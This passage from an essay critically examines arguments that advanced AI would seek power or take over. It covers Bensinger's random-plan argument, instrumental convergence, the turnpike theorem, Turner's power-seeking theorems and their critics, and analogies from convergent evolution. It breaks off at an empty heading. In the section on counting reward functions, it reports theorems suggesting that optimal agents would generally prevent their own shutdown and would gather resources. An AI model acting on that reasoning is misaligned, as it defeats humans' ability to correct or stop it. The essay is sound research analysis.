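Bensinger's premise about random plans is also disputable. A commenter under his essay asked why lethal plans should dominate a sample weighted by length if the plans otherwise only have to succeed. Some readers took the weighting to mean that shorter plans count for more. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves a plan's weight.

If plans have a maximum length, counting them all equally would make less difference than one might expect compared with weighting them by length. A commenter in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* makes the argument for computer programs. If the limit is L bits, a program that needs only ℓ bits leaves L − ℓ bits for filler that does nothing. The filler can take 2^(L−ℓ) forms, so a program one bit shorter has twice as many versions within the limit. Drawing uniformly from these versions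 therefore favours short programs in much the same proportion as weighting by length.

Small differences in length can outweigh large differences in number. If all 1,000 plans in the example above were equally long, the harmful ones would have 99% of the weight. If each of the ten safe plans were seven bits shorter than the harmful ones, each would count 128 times as much, and together they would have 56%. Seven bits is less than computers usually use to store one English letter. If the harmful plans were seven bits shorter instead, the safe plans would have less than 0.01% of the weight. For real plans, the differences in length and number could both be enormous, and Bensinger's essay gives no estimate of either.

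The commenter guessed at the reasoning behind the premise. A plan that takes control of everything can probably survive mistakes in its details, so many slight variations of it would also succeed, which would increase the share of lethal plans in the sample. But a complete plan for taking over the world might easily be longer than one that just achieves the goal, and the length weighting would then reduce that share.

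Bensinger's second reason, that taking resources makes success likelier, may also be weaker than it appears. Drawing a plan at random, trying it once and keeping it only if it works multiplies each plan's weight by its chance of success. This favors a plan that works 90% of the time over one that works 70% of the time by a factor of only 9/7, or about 1.29, an advantage that less than half a bit of extra length would cancel. The effect becomes large only if safe plans hardly ever succeed. If the safe plan worked once in a million attempts, the factor would be 900,000, equivalent to nearly 20 bits of length.

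The commenter suspected that most of the danger came from an unstated assumption that the AI would try to maximise its chance of success. A system might instead take the first plan that seemed good enough, like Simon's satisficing chess players. Its choice would then depend on which plans it considered first, and the commenter saw no way to be confident in advance which those would be.

A plan's success is also limited evidence about the planner's goal. *MIRI's The Problem hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a post criticising another statement of MIRI's case, grants that an AI that builds stadiums would do many things that look goal-directed. It argues that it doesn't follow that the system must either have exactly the right stadium-building goal or cause a disaster. For instance, any finished stadium needed land, but that alone doesn't show whether the builder would have seized the neighbours'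 houses if they had refused to sell.

### Whether training samples plans at random

Quintin Pope posted several objections on Twitter to an earlier draft of the argument, and Bensinger copied them into the comments under his essay. One was that AI training is nothing like random sampling. Developers train neural networks mostly by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors on some examples. Pope called it "wildly wrong" to think of this as drawing at random from all the parameter settings that produce few errors, and cited a paper in support.

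One commenter answered that the paper, even if correct, shows only that gradient descent favours some settings over others. Gradient descent would still be random sampling, with more weight on large connected regions of good settings. Another commenter cited research comparing gradient descent with a much cruder method, which repeatedly picks parameters at random until a set produces few errors. That commenter said the two methods favour similar networks, and that the choice of training algorithm has only a small effect by comparison.

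These replies defend a claim about how training selects a network, but Bensinger's premise is about plans. A network drawn at random from all those that predict human writing well would still answer familiar questions much as people do. So the random-sampling account of training could be accurate, and we could still know little about whether the resulting system's plans resemble random ones.

Bensinger's answer for systems that learn by imitating people is that most ways of imitating humans successfully do not involve being like a human inside, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. Such a system might write ordinary plans for ordinary problems and very different ones for problems that no human has solved. This is possible, but it is a claim about how a system behaves outside its training conditions, and the random-plan argument does not establish it.

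In the same thread, Pope pointed out that one can describe any way of producing plans as random sampling with suitable weights, so the description alone doesn't support a prediction. Anyone who expects disaster needs to say what the weights are and how they differ from those that human learning produces. A commenter called dxu asked why it wasn't enough that they differ, since arbitrary weights seem unlikely to favour the plans that people favour. Pope replied that people also differ in how they learn, without all becoming deadly enemies, and that training on human data gives networks at least some human-like tendencies.

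Another commenter sided with dxu and suggested a better wording of the argument. In this version, human plans have unusual properties that come from features of human biology and culture that large neural networks will lack, so the networks' plans will differ from human plans far more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This wording drops the claim that an AI system's plans are random in any absolute sense. It also makes the argument depend on how much of human psychology a network acquires from its training data, which researchers can investigate.

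Pope also objected that human plans do not look random either. Evolution is a search process that produced brains that learn and plan, which is a second search. If such nested searches tended to produce plans like random successful ones, human plans should look that way too. One commenter replied that humans naturally do not look random to other humans, and took Bensinger to mean only that AI plans would look random compared with human ones. Another granted that people are not reliably ambitious or power-seeking, and that this must be some evidence, though perhaps not much, against expecting those traits in superintelligent AI. Most people have also never had a realistic chance of seizing control of everything, so their restraint is limited evidence of how a system with that chance would behave.

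### A narrow set of efficient solutions

In the same reply on Twitter, Pope doubted that a general intelligence could work on principles fundamentally different from those of the human brain. Jacob Cannell, another commenter under Bensinger's essay, also expected capable minds to vary much less than Bensinger does. He argued that neural networks and brains come to represent the world in similar ways, partly because networks learn from what people have written and partly because physics permits only a narrow set of Pareto-efficient solutions, meaning those that no alternative beats in one respect without being worse in another. If Cannell is right, Bensinger is wrong to expect AI systems to think in ways foreign to people, and the environment is part of the reason.

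*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example in which greater ability makes planners more alike. Two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a given problem the same way than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to odd solutions. We would expect this when a problem has one clearly best answer. But both engines are built only to win, so the example doesn't show what happens when planners share a goal but disagree about which means are acceptable.

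A small set of efficient plans can still contain very different ones. In the example with 1,000 plans, suppose that only the chance of success and whether the plan is harmful matter. If there are no ties, only two plans are efficient. One is the most reliable harmful plan, because no other plan is as reliable. The other is the most reliable safe plan, because any plan with a higher chance of success is harmful. Efficiency alone doesn't determine which of the two a planner chooses.

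One commenter replying to Cannell questioned whether similar data and training objectives make minds alike. The commenter gave the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by a mathematically ideal method but would need impossible amounts of computing power. AIXI could learn to predict its observations of the same world people learn from and still represent that world very differently. The commenter wanted researchers to compare the concepts that networks and people use before concluding that they think alike. Cannell maintained that researchers had been making such comparisons for over a decade, and that the similarity was already known for vision by 2015.

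Cannell did not think that shared representations would make AI safe. People have similar brains and still come into conflict. He pointed out that two AIXI agents could have exactly the same model of the world but reward functions that score its possible states differently. They would then make different plans, and might well end up killing each other.

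## Whether different goals call for the same means

Planners with different goals make different plans, but if the instrumental convergence thesis is true, those plans will rely on many of the same means. An observer could then predict part of what a planner will do without knowing its goals.

The Arbital article on the subject gives the example of a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She can't tell whether the aliens used it to make cars or computers, but she can infer that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with a very wide range of purposes.

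Steve Omohundro made an early case for the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that all computation and physical action require space, time, matter and free energy, and that almost any goal "can be better accomplished by having more of these resources." The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of a convergent instrumental value in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Something qualifies if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Besides resources, the usual candidates include survival, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals.

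The definition doesn't specify what alternative a means is compared with. In Arbital's example, paying someone $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is a better way to get there than doing nothing, but a worse way than buying the ticket from somebody else for $400. For predicting what agents will do, a means counts as convergent only if, for most goals, no plan without it does better.

### The turnpike theorem

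The theory of economic growth has an exact result of this kind. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described it in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), and Lionel McKenzie surveyed later versions in *Turnpike Theory* (1976).

In the original turnpike theorem, a planner runs an economy for a fixed number of years and cares only about the stocks of goods it has at the end. Each year's stocks are the inputs for producing the next year's. Suppose one planner wants to finish with as many ships as possible and another with as much wheat. If they start with the same stocks and have long enough, both of the best plans spend almost all of the years near the same mix of goods, the mix that lets all the stocks grow together at the fastest rate. Each plan leaves that mix only towards the end, to produce ships or wheat. The name comes from a comparison with a driver on a long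 journey, who will take a turnpike, a fast toll road, even if neither her home nor her destination is near it.

Roy Radner's proof (1961) shows why. Let ρ be the factor by which stocks grow each year on the turnpike. One can put prices on the goods such that the total value of the stocks never grows faster than ρ, and grows by at most (1 − δ)ρ in any year that the economy spends well away from the turnpike mix. Over T years, a plan that spends N of them away can multiply the starting value by at most

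ρ^T × (1 − δ)^N.

The planner could instead have moved to the turnpike at the start and stayed until nearly the end. That would have brought her at least c × ρ^T, where c is less than 1 because changing the mix is wasteful, but does not depend on T. The best plan can't do worse than this, so (1 − δ)^N ≥ c, which limits N:

N ≤ ln c / ln(1 − δ).

Suppose each year away from the turnpike reduces that year's growth factor by at least 2%, and getting on and off the turnpike reduces the final total by half. Then an optimal plan spends at most 34 years away from it. That could be most of a 50-year plan, but an optimal 1,000-year plan would spend at least 966 years near the turnpike, whether the goal is ships or wheat.

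The turnpike result depends on strong assumptions. All the planners must know the same technology and be able to reach the turnpike from their starting stocks. Production must have constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles the output, and planners must be able to combine methods. No essential input can be in fixed supply. There must be a single fastest-growing mix, and every other mix must lose value by comparison. The turnpike must also provide some of what the planner finally wants.

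If two mixes grew equally fast, two planners could choose different ones without either losing by it. If land ran short, growth at a constant rate would have to stop. If the planners also cared about what people consumed along the way, they would no longer aim for the fastest growth. Later versions of the theorem cover such planners, but the path they settle near can depend on their tastes.

Where the assumptions hold, the planners share much more than Bostrom's definition requires. An observer who saw either economy in its middle years could predict the next year's stocks quite well, but not whether they would end up as ships or wheat.

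### Counting reward functions

Turner helped prove the best-known theorems in favour of instrumental convergence years before he replied to Davis and Bensinger. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites turnpike theory as a precursor, but allows goals to concern anything.

The environment model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function scores each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy gives the largest possible expected discounted total reward. Since only the reward function represents the goal, one can vary it while keeping the rest of the environment the same and see how optimal policies change.

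In the main example, an agent first chooses between three paths. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. Another leads to a room on the left with two places, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 for good, but from L2 it has to go back to L1. The third leads to a room on the right with two places, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay at either or move between them. The agent can never return to the start.

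Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state s if it acted optimally, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front converts the result into an average per step.

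Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2 over all the reward functions. An agent at R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. The power of L1 lies in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step. By the same reasoning, an agent that can move at once to any of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

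These figures depend on which rewards are likely. If only the shutdown state ever had a reward, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting permutations of a reward function, which keep the same list of rewards but change which states get them.

The room on the right contains a copy of the one on the left, because anything the agent can do with L1 and L2 it can also do with R1 and R2. Take any reward function R that makes going left strictly better than going right. Exchange the rewards of the two rooms, entrance for entrance, L1 for R1 and L2 for R2, and call the result R′. Going right is now strictly better:

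best right under R′ ≥ best left under R > best right under R ≥ best left under R′.

The first step holds because the agent can carry out its old left-hand plan in the right-hand room. The last step holds because every left-hand plan under R′ matches a right-hand plan that was already available under R. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right, so among all the permutations of any reward function, at least as many favour right as left. The reverse is false, because the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2.

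For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is one of several states where it could remain, and for most permutations the best policy ends in one of the others. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they could. The theorem applies just as well to a robot that could stand for ever on a certain spot in the middle of a room. Standing there differs from shutdown only in that the robot can leave. For most permutations, the best policy doesn't end with the robot on that spot, although it may well cross it.

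The agent must also look far enough ahead. If γ is 0, it compares only the rewards at the two entrances, and neither room has an advantage.

### Planners that fall short of the best

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require systems to be optimal, which real systems rarely are. In a simplified scene from the video game Pac-Man, going left means death by a ghost and going right leads to either an apple or a cherry. Of the six ways to assign three different scores to these three outcomes, two rank death highest and four rank a fruit highest.

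Their general result concerns a planner whose choice depends on settings such as a reward function. Suppose that each setting that makes it choose from a small set of outcomes has n permuted versions that make it choose from a larger set, and that different settings share none of these versions. Then at least n times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Leaving ties aside, the larger set's share is at least n/(n + 1). In the Pac-Man example n is 2, so the share is at least two thirds. A third fruit would raise n to 3 and the minimum share to three quarters.

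Turner and Tadepalli call a planner retargetable if changing its settings can redirect its choice in this way. A planner that picks the outcome with the highest score is retargetable, and so is one that picks the outcome with the lowest score. Picking an outcome at random also counts, since two of the three outcomes are fruit. The theorem therefore doesn't require planners to be clever, but it doesn't hold for a planner that runs into the ghost whatever its settings are.

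The prediction can reverse depending on whether goals concern actions or their outcomes. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the player will die unless it climbs down. If its settings attach scores to the first action, at least four times as many permutations favour one of the other four actions, which lead to death, as favour climbing down. If its settings attach scores to later outcomes, most permutations favour climbing down and surviving. A forecaster therefore has to know which kind of goals a system has, and that is a fact about the selection rule.

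Ability matters too. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room of the game, so rewards for reaching other rooms can't affect its behaviour. An algorithm that explores further will fetch a sword from another room if the sword is worth more than the key in the first one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and that the systems they produce will therefore tend more strongly to keep their options open. If so, greater ability could make planners more alike even when their goals differ. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few algorithms in one game and is far from establishing a general law.

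### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue whatever is useful for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two halves of this inference and adds a third claim, which he thinks the case for catastrophe needs:

- **Goal Realization:** several values would raise an agent's chances of realising its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
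- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit, because an agent has more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Goal Pursuit does not imply the catastrophic version either. Most people want to be paid for their work, but few would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world.

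A defender can answer that these scruples are themselves final goals, and that someone whose only goal was getting money might well rob the bank. Arbital applies this reasoning to an AI that wants only paperclips. Trading honestly with people may produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but if taking over all the available matter would produce still more, the AI has no reason to respect property. This is a good reply for agents with one simple goal, but it leaves open whether the systems people build will be like that.

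Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Turner and colleagues but doubts that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Turner and colleagues count an agent as more powerful when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes it from others.

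Thorstad also changes their example by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so by the theorem at least as many permutations favour entering Dreamland as favour either room. Anyone who trusts the count should then expect most agents to enter Dreamland, which would make them easy to contain. One could reply that an intelligent agent would see all those states as much the same and value them alike, but that means no longer treating every permutation as equally relevant.

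The second answer seems right to me as a matter of

 common sense, but it has a price. How many states an environment has depends on how finely somebody describes it, and splitting shutdown into a thousand nearly identical states changes the count without changing anything an agent would care about. One could count goals differently, for example by how briefly one can state them, as Arbital suggests. A count of that kind would treat the sheep as interchangeable, but the permutation theorems would no longer apply to it directly.

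Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are poor evidence of which goals an agent could easily have had. An agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 2 to L1 and L2, 1 to R1 and R2, and 0 to everywhere else prefers shutdown. Exchanging the rewards of shutdown and R2 makes it prefer the room on the right, but this doesn't show that the agent nearly had the second set of rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could exchange those numbers on paper, but he was never close to being brought up with the reversed values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of permutations that favour crime, but would hardly make him more likely to commit one.

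Defenders of instrumental convergence mostly grant that counting the goals that favor a strategy doesn't predict which systems people will build. Arbital describes instrumental convergence as a claim about the whole range of possible agents, not about what any particular laboratory will make. On this view, developers can make a system that doesn't gather resources, but they have to do it deliberately, and if they fail, the system will gather resources by default. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

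The dispute then depends on how close training comes to the goals developers intend. Thorstad expects a highly intelligent system to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst permutations. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. That is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own. But the theorems don't model training, so they can't show that Thorstad is wrong.

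### How strong the tendency is

J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by working out what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds some biases, which Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, lists as preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow finds no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he found give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

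The bias towards choices that leave more options open can be very small. Suppose one door leads to ten lasting outcomes and another to eleven, and the agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the 21. The agent takes the second door with probability 11/21, or about 52%. If the doors led to one outcome and a thousand, the probability would be 99.9%. Both cases satisfy the theorem that at least half of the permutations favour the larger set. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires knowing the sizes of the two sets, and there is no agreed way to count them for real choices.

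Gallow also questions whether keeping options open would lead an agent to take power away from people. As Thorstad reports the argument, disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent may also prefer to keep an option without wanting to make it as secure as possible. For example, a hiker may choose a path that lets her take the ferry later, but not want to buy the ferry to make sure it runs.

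### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which is the average value it places on the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He treats the agent's goals as unknown and assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it, that no region of possible values has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. In each situation, the agent chooses from a set of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes. An agent with more power has a larger set to choose from.

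Tarsney proves that when one set of options contains all of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent almost surely chooses it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. He takes these results as some support for the older claims. Survival doesn't shrink the set, because a dead agent can influence nothing and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information doesn't shrink it either, since the agent can ignore what it learns.

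Gallow had objected that a similar definition makes the claim that power is useful true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power, but he admits that they rarely apply directly. Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, so neither option's set of possibilities contains the other's.

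One could compare such sets by relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but Tarsney shows that this can fail to give the larger set any advantage. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two, so going down offers a relabelled copy of that lottery plus an extra one. Yet an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because it helps only agents who would have gone down without it.

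Some choices can't be settled without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. A second option lets the agent pick one outcome to have a 3/12 chance and gives each of the others a 1/12 chance. The table shows the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each option.

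| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, and the second wants a better chance of the one it likes. How common each kind of agent is determines which option an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that any attempt to rank all situations by power will leave some pairs of options unranked or sometimes fail to predict which one agents tend to choose.

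The problem becomes less serious as an agent approaches absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, which is the best position an expected utility maximiser could be in. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis has more predictive value if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining that much power, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. At present, even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and pursuing it is risky and closes off other possibilities. In a world like this, the thesis may have relatively little predictive value.

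Tarsney also considers agents that object to seeking power in itself. If such an objection can be strong enough, no means is certain to attract every agent. But he suggests that when we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. As with the permutations, this argument depends on our not knowing the goals, and developers who train a system have at least some influence over them. Tarsney still thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent system seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

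### Similar means and opposed plans

Even when most goals favour gaining resources, they don't favour the same way of gaining them. Arbital contrasts "acquire resources" with mining them with pickaxes. A planner making paperclips probably can't do better by acquiring no resources, but it has many better ways to acquire them than pickaxes. A planner that wants diamonds and one that wants paperclips may both look for efficient ways to move energy and still build different factories. These arguments support a shared preference for broad kinds of means, such as keeping options open, but not the detailed forecasts that the turnpike theorem allows under its much stronger assumptions.

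Planners who favour the same means may or may not get in each other's way. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever toppings another suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at once. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could get what they wanted only if the others couldn't prevent it.

Turner describes a world in which an AI would have no reason to seek power over people, even if its goals were very different from theirs. The universe has two halves, with a person in one and the AI in the other. After the person gives the AI its goals, neither half can affect the other. Both the person and the AI value the universe by adding up the value of its two halves. If the AI considers only what its actions cause, it can't change the value of the person's half, so it gains nothing by trying to harm or control anyone there.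 It might still gather all the resources in its own half and use them for something the person would hate. Turner notes that an AI that makes decisions in another way might behave differently, for example by committing itself in advance to a threat. For the simpler kind of AI, the separation removes the conflict without changing either side's goals or making resources less useful.

Planners who agree about the facts can still come into conflict, like Cannell's two AIXI agents. Suppose two planners with identical beliefs want the same ten tonnes of steel, one to make paperclips and the other to make staples. If they share the steel, each gets five tonnes. If only one attacks, the fighting destroys two tonnes and the attacker takes the remaining eight. If both attack, the fighting destroys four tonnes and each gets three. Both planners can work out that attacking is better whatever the other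 does, since it yields eight tonnes instead of five if the other shares, and three instead of none if the other attacks. They therefore both plan to attack, and each gets two tonnes less than if both had shared.

If both planners wanted as many paperclips as possible and didn't mind who made them, neither would attack, because fighting would only destroy steel. The conflict comes from the difference in their goals, but it also depends on the environment. If a lone attack destroyed six tonnes, the attacker would get only four, and the paperclip maker would do better to share with a staple maker that was also willing to share.

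## What convergent evolution shows about independent solutions

Counting possible plans or goals can show that a strategy is widely useful, but not how often real searches end up using it. Evolution provides a long record of such searches, and many lineages with quite different ancestors have evolved similar bodies or habits. If an environment allows only a few good solutions, lineages that adapt to it separately should repeatedly evolve the same ones.

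### Copying and independent invention

Two species may share a trait because they inherited it from the same ancestor, or because each lineage evolved it separately. Only separate evolution is evidence that the environment favours that trait over others. An inherited trait must have worked well enough to survive, but many alternatives might have worked just as well.

Suppose a problem has ten equally good solutions, and each lineage is equally likely to evolve any of them. Two independent lineages would evolve the same one one time in ten, and four would do so one time in a thousand. If four independent lineages do share a solution, the ten solutions probably differed in quality or in how easy they were to reach. Four lineages that inherited their solution from one ancestor would share it however many good solutions there were, so they count as a single observation.

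In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett explains how to tell copying from reinvention. Independent searches may well agree on a design that is clearly the best, but they are very unlikely to agree on arbitrary details or mistakes. The ear bones of mammals, for example, correspond to some of the jaw bones of reptiles. Hearing doesn't require ear bones to have that origin, so the correspondence points to common descent. Dennett also describes how the historian Otto Neugebauer received a photograph of a scrap of Greek papyrus in 1988 and worked out that its column of numbers came from a Babylonian table of the moon's positions. Astronomers who had made their own calculations might have come close to those numbers, but would not have matched them exactly.

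Sensible behaviour is hard to trace to a common origin, because anyone might have thought of it. As far as Dennett knows, hunters in every culture throw their spears pointed end first, and explaining this doesn't require a special gene. He also recalls playing an early computer game in which players hunted each other through a maze. Other players kept shooting him from behind, so he backed into a dead end and waited with his finger on the trigger, much as a moray eel waits in its hole. He doesn't think he inherited this strategy from the distant ancestor he shares with moray eels.

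Dennett suggests imagining a roomful of roughly rational robots with no ancestry and asking whether they would soon behave in the same way. If they would, human descent isn't needed to explain the behaviour. The test is weakened by the fact that whoever imagines the robots may credit them with whatever people find obvious. Real AI systems are an imperfect substitute because shared training can make them alike, as common descent does with species.

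### Forced moves and good tricks

In chess, a forced move is the only move that avoids disaster. The rules allow others, but any competent player can see that they lose. Dennett thinks living things face forced moves too. Complex molecules break down over time, so anything that lasts has to take in fresh materials and renew itself. It also needs some sort of boundary, or it would waste effort trying to preserve everything around it. In automated planning, a landmark is a condition that every successful plan must meet at some point, so a metabolism is a landmark for staying alive.

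Dennett calls a solution a good trick if it brings a large advantage but lineages can survive without it. His main example is eyes, which have evolved independently many times, though plants do well without them. For an animal that moves around in a clear, well-lit medium, vision is an efficient way to get accurate information about distant things. Dennett would therefore not be surprised to find eyes on moving creatures on other planets with transparent atmospheres. He would be astonished, however, to find creatures that pursue projects but have no metabolism.

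Both kinds of necessity are conditional. Given a particular goal and circumstances, a creature either has to do something or would do well to. The more widely the circumstances hold, the more widely we should expect to find the solution. Some circumstances are accidents of history. A lineage may once have had several ways to solve a problem, but once it has evolved one of them, it may have no real choice about the next step. Another lineage that began differently may then face other forced moves in the same surroundings.

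Dennett imagines contact with intelligent aliens to show how strongly a similarity suggests a historical connection. It would not be surprising if they used our arithmetic, because there is no equally good alternative. Counting in tens would be more surprising, since we probably do it because we have ten fingers, and the Maya counted in twenties. If the aliens wrote their numbers with the symbols 1, 2 and 3, we could be sure they had some historical connection with us, because countless other shapes would work equally well.

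We can't judge which kind of similarity we have found without knowing the alternatives. Dennett admits that five fingers might have advantages nobody has noticed, in which case aliens might have five fingers too.

Predicting a solution before finding it is a better test than explaining it afterwards. Dennett repeats a story about the biologist Richard Alexander, who worked out in a lecture what sort of mammal could live in colonies like those of termites, where only a few members breed. He concluded that it would need underground burrows with plenty of large tubers, in a tropical climate and heavy clay soil. After the lecture, someone told him that the naked mole rat, an African rodent whose colonies have a single breeding female, fit his description. The prediction is impressive, but one success is weak evidence of how often such reasoning works, because people are less likely to retell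 failed predictions.

### Replaying the tape of life

Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist, argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life could easily have gone differently. He doubted that anything like human beings would appear again if that history were rewound like a tape to some point in the distant past and replayed, even a million times. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale, a deposit of well-preserved fossils from the Cambrian period. Many of its animals look very strange, and most died out. Gould suspected that luck largely decided which ones survived, and challenged any palaeontologist to say how they could have predicted the survivors without hindsight.

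Dennett answers that nobody should expect to pick out the survivors from fossil outlines, because the outlines show too little about how well the animals were built. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that the survivors were better designed, so the role of luck in the Burgess Shale remains undecided.

Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, helped reinterpret the Burgess Shale fossils and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that convergence is so common that a replay would probably produce many familiar forms, including something like human intelligence. In an earlier review, which Dennett quotes, he objected that Gould gave too little attention to cases like the kiwi, a bird that has come to resemble mammals in many ways. Dennett largely agrees with Conway Morris, and expects whichever lineages survive to evolve the same good tricks.

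Specifying what a replay of evolution is supposed to repeat resolves part of the disagreement. The biologist John Maynard Smith, whom Dennett also quotes, predicted that many animals would evolve eyes in a replay from the Cambrian. He would also bet on powered flight, since it has evolved four times, but with less confidence because animals might never leave the water. He agreed with Gould that nobody could predict which major groups would survive. So the roles that organisms play could be fairly predictable even if the lineages that fill them are not. Human-like intelligence is harder to judge because it has appeared only once on Earth, which leaves no independent cases to compare.

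Gould described replaying evolution in two ways. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that he first imagines starting again from identical conditions, but later asks what would follow from a slight difference at the start. For planners, the corresponding questions are whether the same planner would choose the same plan twice, and whether two slightly different planners would agree. A planner could choose the same plan every time and still disagree with one that differs slightly from it. Biologists mostly accept that chance and history play some part in evolution, and *Replaying evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes the debate as being about how large that part is.

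If the environment strongly favours certain solutions, traits that evolved only once need explaining. Geerat Vermeij's *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006) compares 23 innovations that biologists had regarded as unique with 55 that evolved more than once. The supposedly unique ones were significantly older. Vermeij suggests that some of them seem unique because the evidence of other cases has been lost. He concludes that the details of evolution depend on history, but that important functions and directions of change are repeatable. The age difference could also arise if the first organisms to find a solution kept later ones from benefiting from it. A trait could then be unique even though many lineages were capable of evolving it.

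Some repeated innovations are weak evidence about the environment. The philosopher Russell Powell argues in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) that a long list of convergences proves less than it seems to, because many of the lineages on it share the same developmental machinery. Organisms that develop in similar ways tend to produce similar variations. Suppose ten solutions are equally good, but two lineages share an inherited way of developing that gives one solution a 90% chance of arising first and the other nine equal shares of the remaining 10%. The two lineages would then evolve the same solution about 81% of the time, although each evolved it separately and the environment favoured none of the ten.

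Animal markings may be a real example. Dennett cites mathematical models by James Murray in which the process that distributes colour on a growing animal easily produces a spotted body with a striped tail, but not a striped body with a spotted tail. If the models are right, the lack of spotted tails on striped animals is not evidence of which pattern would be more useful. Powell holds that convergence is good evidence about the environment only when the lineages began with sufficiently different machinery.

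### Lizards on four islands

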